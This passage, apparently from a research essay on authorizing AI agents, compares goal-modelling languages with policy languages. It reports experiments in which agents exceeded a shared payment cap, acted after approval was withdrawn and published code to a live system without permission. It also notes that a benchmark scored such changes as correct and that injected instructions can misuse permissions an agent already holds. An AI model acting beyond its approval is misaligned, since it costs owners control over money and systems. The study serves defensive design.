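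*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation as assigning a task together with authority, responsibility and accountability. In this experiment, the specialist already had the authority but received the task from someone without it. Combining the task and the authority in one concept hides this problem, whereas SI* at least records them separately.

In another experiment, five customer service agents could each pay compensation up to their own limit, but the company also capped the total per customer. The agents exceeded the cap in 47 of 60 runs, although they could look up earlier payments. Under stronger pressure to perform, they checked less often and paid more. As with Dana's 600 euros, the specification has to cover the total, and software has to track payments against it.

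### Approvals that no longer apply

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 17 security advisories from three agent products in which an agent acted outside its approval. In 12 of them, the approval had never covered the action, for instance because the user saw only part of a command. In the other five, something had changed since the approval, such as the contents of an approved script.

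Experiments tested what agents do when someone withdraws an approval, or a fact it depends on changes, partway through a task. The agents' instructions allowed them to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. The table shows how often each model completed the task without authority.

| Model | No notice | Notice of the change | Could check the status |
|---|---|---|---|
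| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused some requests. The three strongest models nearly always stopped when they received a notice in time, but only GPT made good use of the chance to check for itself. An agent can't obey a withdrawal of approval it doesn't know about, so the service also has to check that the approval still holds.

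In a coding test, the same three models published code to a live system in all 12 runs after the owner had withdrawn permission, because the service didn't check the approval. When the service did check, they never published to the live system, and in 11 of 12 runs they used a test system instead, which their instructions allowed. A standard benchmark for customer service agents gave full marks to similar unauthorized changes, because it scores only the final state of the database.

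Products differ in what they recheck. LangChain's approval step and the OpenHands SDK run an approved call without rechecking the approval. OpenAI's Agents SDK ties an approval to one call and its arguments. Claude Code rechecks where a file path leads when it opens the file.

Santos-Grueiro adds that even when Dana's approval is tied to one fare and one payee, the service must check the approval and make the change in one indivisible step. Otherwise, Dana could withdraw her approval between the check and the change.

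### What a goal model would have exposed

Nobody has modelled these systems in SI* or STS-ml, so the following judgements are based on the languages' rules rather than on actual models.

| Failure | Would a model have exposed it? | Is a run-time check necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| A security rule exists only as text | No, and a model can't enforce it either | Yes |
| A sub-agent gets a broader token than it needs | Yes in SI*, if the model shows what the token really allows | Yes |
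| Restricted data reaches the wrong person | Yes in STS-ml, probably not in SI* | Yes |
| Several payments exceed a shared limit | No, since neither language can add | Yes |
| An approval doesn't cover the action | No | Yes |
| Someone withdraws an approval during a task | No, since neither language represents time | Yes |
| An injected instruction uses a permission the agent already has | Not under the SI* rules, and in STS-ml only if someone draws the misuse | Yes |
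| Two rules make a legitimate task impossible | Yes, if the model includes both | No |

The leaked employee records are the best example of why modelling is useful. In STS-ml, the analyst would show the requester reading an answer that contains performance ratings. Nobody authorized the requester to read those ratings, so the default prohibition applies and the analysis reports a violation. The company would have learned before building anything that the handoff must include the requester's identity. In SI*, by contrast, the specialist has the task and the permission, so the rules allow the requester to obtain the result.

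Even the STS-ml model couldn't decide individual requests, because the next person to ask might be a manager with full access. It can show that a check is missing, but software has to perform the check each time.

An SI* diagram of the shared limit would show five roles spending the same money. That might prompt a reviewer to ask about the total, but the solver wouldn't check it. Formal Tropos handles mismatched approvals better than either language because it can be used to find a history in which the assistant pays a fare that Dana didn't approve.

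### The case for using only a policy language

If nearly every failure calls for a run-time check, a team could skip the goal model and write the policy directly. The same text would then define the permission and control the software, so there would be no errors from translating a model into a policy. Policies and credentials can also include amounts and expiry times, which SI* and STS-ml handle badly or not at all.

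A policy can still be analysed before deployment. AgentCap's analyser checks for combinations of permissions that would let private data out, and for tasks that the rules make impossible. In a customer service policy, it found that no agent could delete a customer, because one rule required a permission that another rule excluded. STS-Tool does a similar analysis, but AgentCap analyses the rules that will actually run.

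All these systems assume that the policy is correct. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao write that their tools "cannot compensate for an incorrectly trusted source or an over-permissive policy". Some of the attacks that still worked against AgentCap succeeded because the policy didn't mark an argument for checking or left a source unlabelled. Santos-Grueiro proves, with a computer-checked counterexample, that a service can enforce an incomplete policy perfectly and still permit a forbidden action. Working out what the policy should contain is requirements work, which Ge and colleagues found to be the least studied part of building agents.

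AgentCap's policies also don't record who owns a resource. A developer could write the `pay_flight` rule without asking Dana, and the analyser would not flag it. SI* and STS-ml can trace a permission back to its owner and report when that link is missing.

This reply identifies a real gap but doesn't show that goal models are the best way to fill it. Designers could add an owner field to a policy language, and a good checklist might reveal the same missing rules. None of these studies compared policies written with and without a goal model. If Dana has one assistant and uses only her own card and calendar, a policy file is probably enough. A goal model is more useful when the card belongs to her employer, the calendar includes her colleagues' meetings and the hotel agent works for another company, because it is much less obvious who has the right to grant each permission.
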